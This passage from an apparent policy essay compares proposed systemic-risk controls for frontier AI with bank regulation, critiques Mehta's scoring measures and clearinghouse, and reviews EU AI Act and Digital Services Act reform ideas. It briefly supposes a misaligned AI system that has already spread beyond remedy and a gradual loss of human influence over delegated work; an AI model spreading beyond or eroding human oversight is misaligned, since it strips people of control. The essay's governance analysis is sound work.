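Two other measures determine how strict the controls should be. One counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with less weight for the company's own staff and for testers with limited access. In the example, this weighting reduces 1,680 hours to 588, below the required 1,000. The other measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. The model scores 0.62, below the required 0.75. The company would have to suspend the model's access to other software, stop adding users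 and pay for independent testing.

Mehta would also create a tier of "systemically important AI institutions", whose failure or compromise would have serious consequences for the whole AI industry. Requirements for these companies would depend on their total footprint, not just one model. Requirements would also tighten when capabilities were advancing quickly across the industry and loosen when progress slowed, like the capital buffer that banks must build up in booms.

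### Where the comparison with banks fails

Bank capital absorbs losses, but none of Mehta's controls do. More testing may make a failure less likely, but it doesn't absorb the losses when one occurs. The closest AI equivalents to capital are probably outside the AI companies, such as insurance staff who can still settle claims by hand, or a second provider with spare computing capacity.

Mehta lists further differences. Capability doesn't appear on a balance sheet that an auditor could check, and no market price indicates that a laboratory is dangerous. AI advances in weeks or months, while credit booms take years. A central bank can lend almost without limit in a banking panic, but nobody has a comparable remedy for a misaligned system that has already spread.

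The measure itself is also weak because Mehta scores autonomy and reach relative to the industry leader. If every company doubled the number of systems its models could affect, every reach score would stay the same although society was twice as exposed. A measure meant to reveal danger across the industry would therefore miss growth that all companies share, except growth in compute. The total also doesn't reflect how similar the models are. Two models that score 4 × 10^25 each add up to 8 × 10^25 whether or not they share a hidden flaw. Mehta would track shared data, suppliers and base models separately, but concedes that the measurements this requires don't exist yet.

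The boundary of the system is also unclear. A bank supervisor has a list of licensed banks and a fairly settled idea of what they must keep doing, such as making payments. For Mehta, the system is a small group of frontier laboratories. In the bakery example it is a regional credit market, and in the example of the emergency patients it is a group of hospitals. None of these lenders or hospitals would appear in Mehta's figures, even if they all used AI every day.

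Nobody has tested the measures, and Mehta describes the thresholds as illustrations. Companies would also have reasons to manipulate the measures, as banks have done with their own risk models. Basel III now limits how far a bank can lower its requirements by using its own model. If the standard method gives risk-weighted assets of 100 billion euros, the bank must use at least 72.5 billion, even if its own model gives a lower figure. Mehta suggests similar standard tables for scoring AI systems. Even accurate reports would leave some causes unclear. Nagaraj and Lee showed that contagion and a shared fault can look the same until someone deliberately changes the connections between agents.

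Mehta also warns that the figures could give false assurance, and that a government could use the clearinghouse for surveillance or to punish companies it dislikes. The proposed safeguards include limits on how the data can be used and a date on which the system would expire unless legislators renewed it. The clearinghouse is the most convincing part of the proposal, because it could reveal a weakness shared by several companies even if the scores proved useless.

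### Reforms to the EU's digital laws

Hacker and colleagues want the AI Act to define systemic risk separately from deciding which models carry duties. A risk would be systemic if it were large and able to spread, even if it were not specific to the most advanced models or did not affect the Union market. A separate list would limit the duties to certain providers, based on compute, test results, a model's release date or the size of the company.

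With this change, a provider that remained on the list could no longer dismiss large-scale discrimination by showing that older models are just as biased. But it would still assess only its own models, and a lender with its own small scoring model would probably remain off the list.

Hacker and colleagues propose a joint assessment under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which would close a different gap. If a model on a social network produced slightly biased text, the platform would have to stop its recommender from concentrating that text on vulnerable users, even if that reduced engagement somewhat. The Commission directly supervises systemic-risk duties under both laws, as Palumbo notes, so it wouldn't need a new authority to compare the results. The joint assessment would work well for a chatbot inside a platform, but not for effects that arise between two platforms.

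In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) accept that one company should have the main responsibility before a product goes on sale, to avoid duplicate work. Once it is on sale, they want every company in the value chain to share the information that others need to resolve an incident. But if a software company discovers a serious fault in a general-purpose model that doesn't count as posing systemic risk, the AI Act doesn't require the company and the model's provider to share information about the incident, so other customers may find the same fault only when it harms someone.

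Meyers and colleagues want industry to build systems for sharing information about incidents, with common formats and protection for trade secrets. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, and both might prefer a system that companies run themselves. But the paper also says that the Act barely considers the role of cloud platforms that distribute many models, a business both companies are in. A duty to warn would suit these platforms well because they know which customers use a faulty model.

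The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must assign the oversight, ownership, monitoring and independent checking of systemic risk to particular people within the company. No rule assigns these tasks for risks that arise between companies. The European Systemic Risk Board carries out some of these tasks in finance. A similar board for AI would need data from deployers as well as providers, and some influence over the authorities that supervise them.

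### Which tool fits which mechanism

The table matches each mechanism with the tools most likely to help, including some that exist only as proposals.

| Mechanism | Most suitable tools | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Common exposure | Product liability for a shared defect, and the same stress test for all deployers | Sound models that react in the same way, unless someone runs the test |
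| Cascade | Joint liability, incident sharing and Mehta's clearinghouse | Sound firms that bring each other down through markets |
| Feedback loop | Joint assessment under both EU laws, and repeated stress tests | Loops that pass through many companies or the public web |
| Accumulated harm | A wider definition of systemic risk, and collective lawsuits where there is a breach | Lawful effects that are small at each company |
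| Structural dependence | Direct oversight of critical suppliers | Most sectors outside finance, and the loss of human skills |
| Gradual loss of human influence | None | Nearly all of it |

The regulatory gaps around structural dependence are fairly easy to fill. A government could extend the DORA approach to hospitals or power companies and require them to practise working for a day without their main AI provider, much like the test Ticong suggests for individual companies.

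Lawful effects that accumulate across companies are harder to deal with. A wider definition would include them, but someone would still have to add up small changes at many companies and decide when the total was too large. A stress test can't do this, because it examines how a system reacts to a sudden shock, and these effects build up without one.

These tools are least suited to a gradual loss of human influence, because nobody suffers an injury that a court would recognise, and every bank, cloud service and AI model could pass its tests. A supervisor would need a mandate to object when people could no longer take back work they had handed to AI, and neither DORA nor Mehta's proposal provides one.
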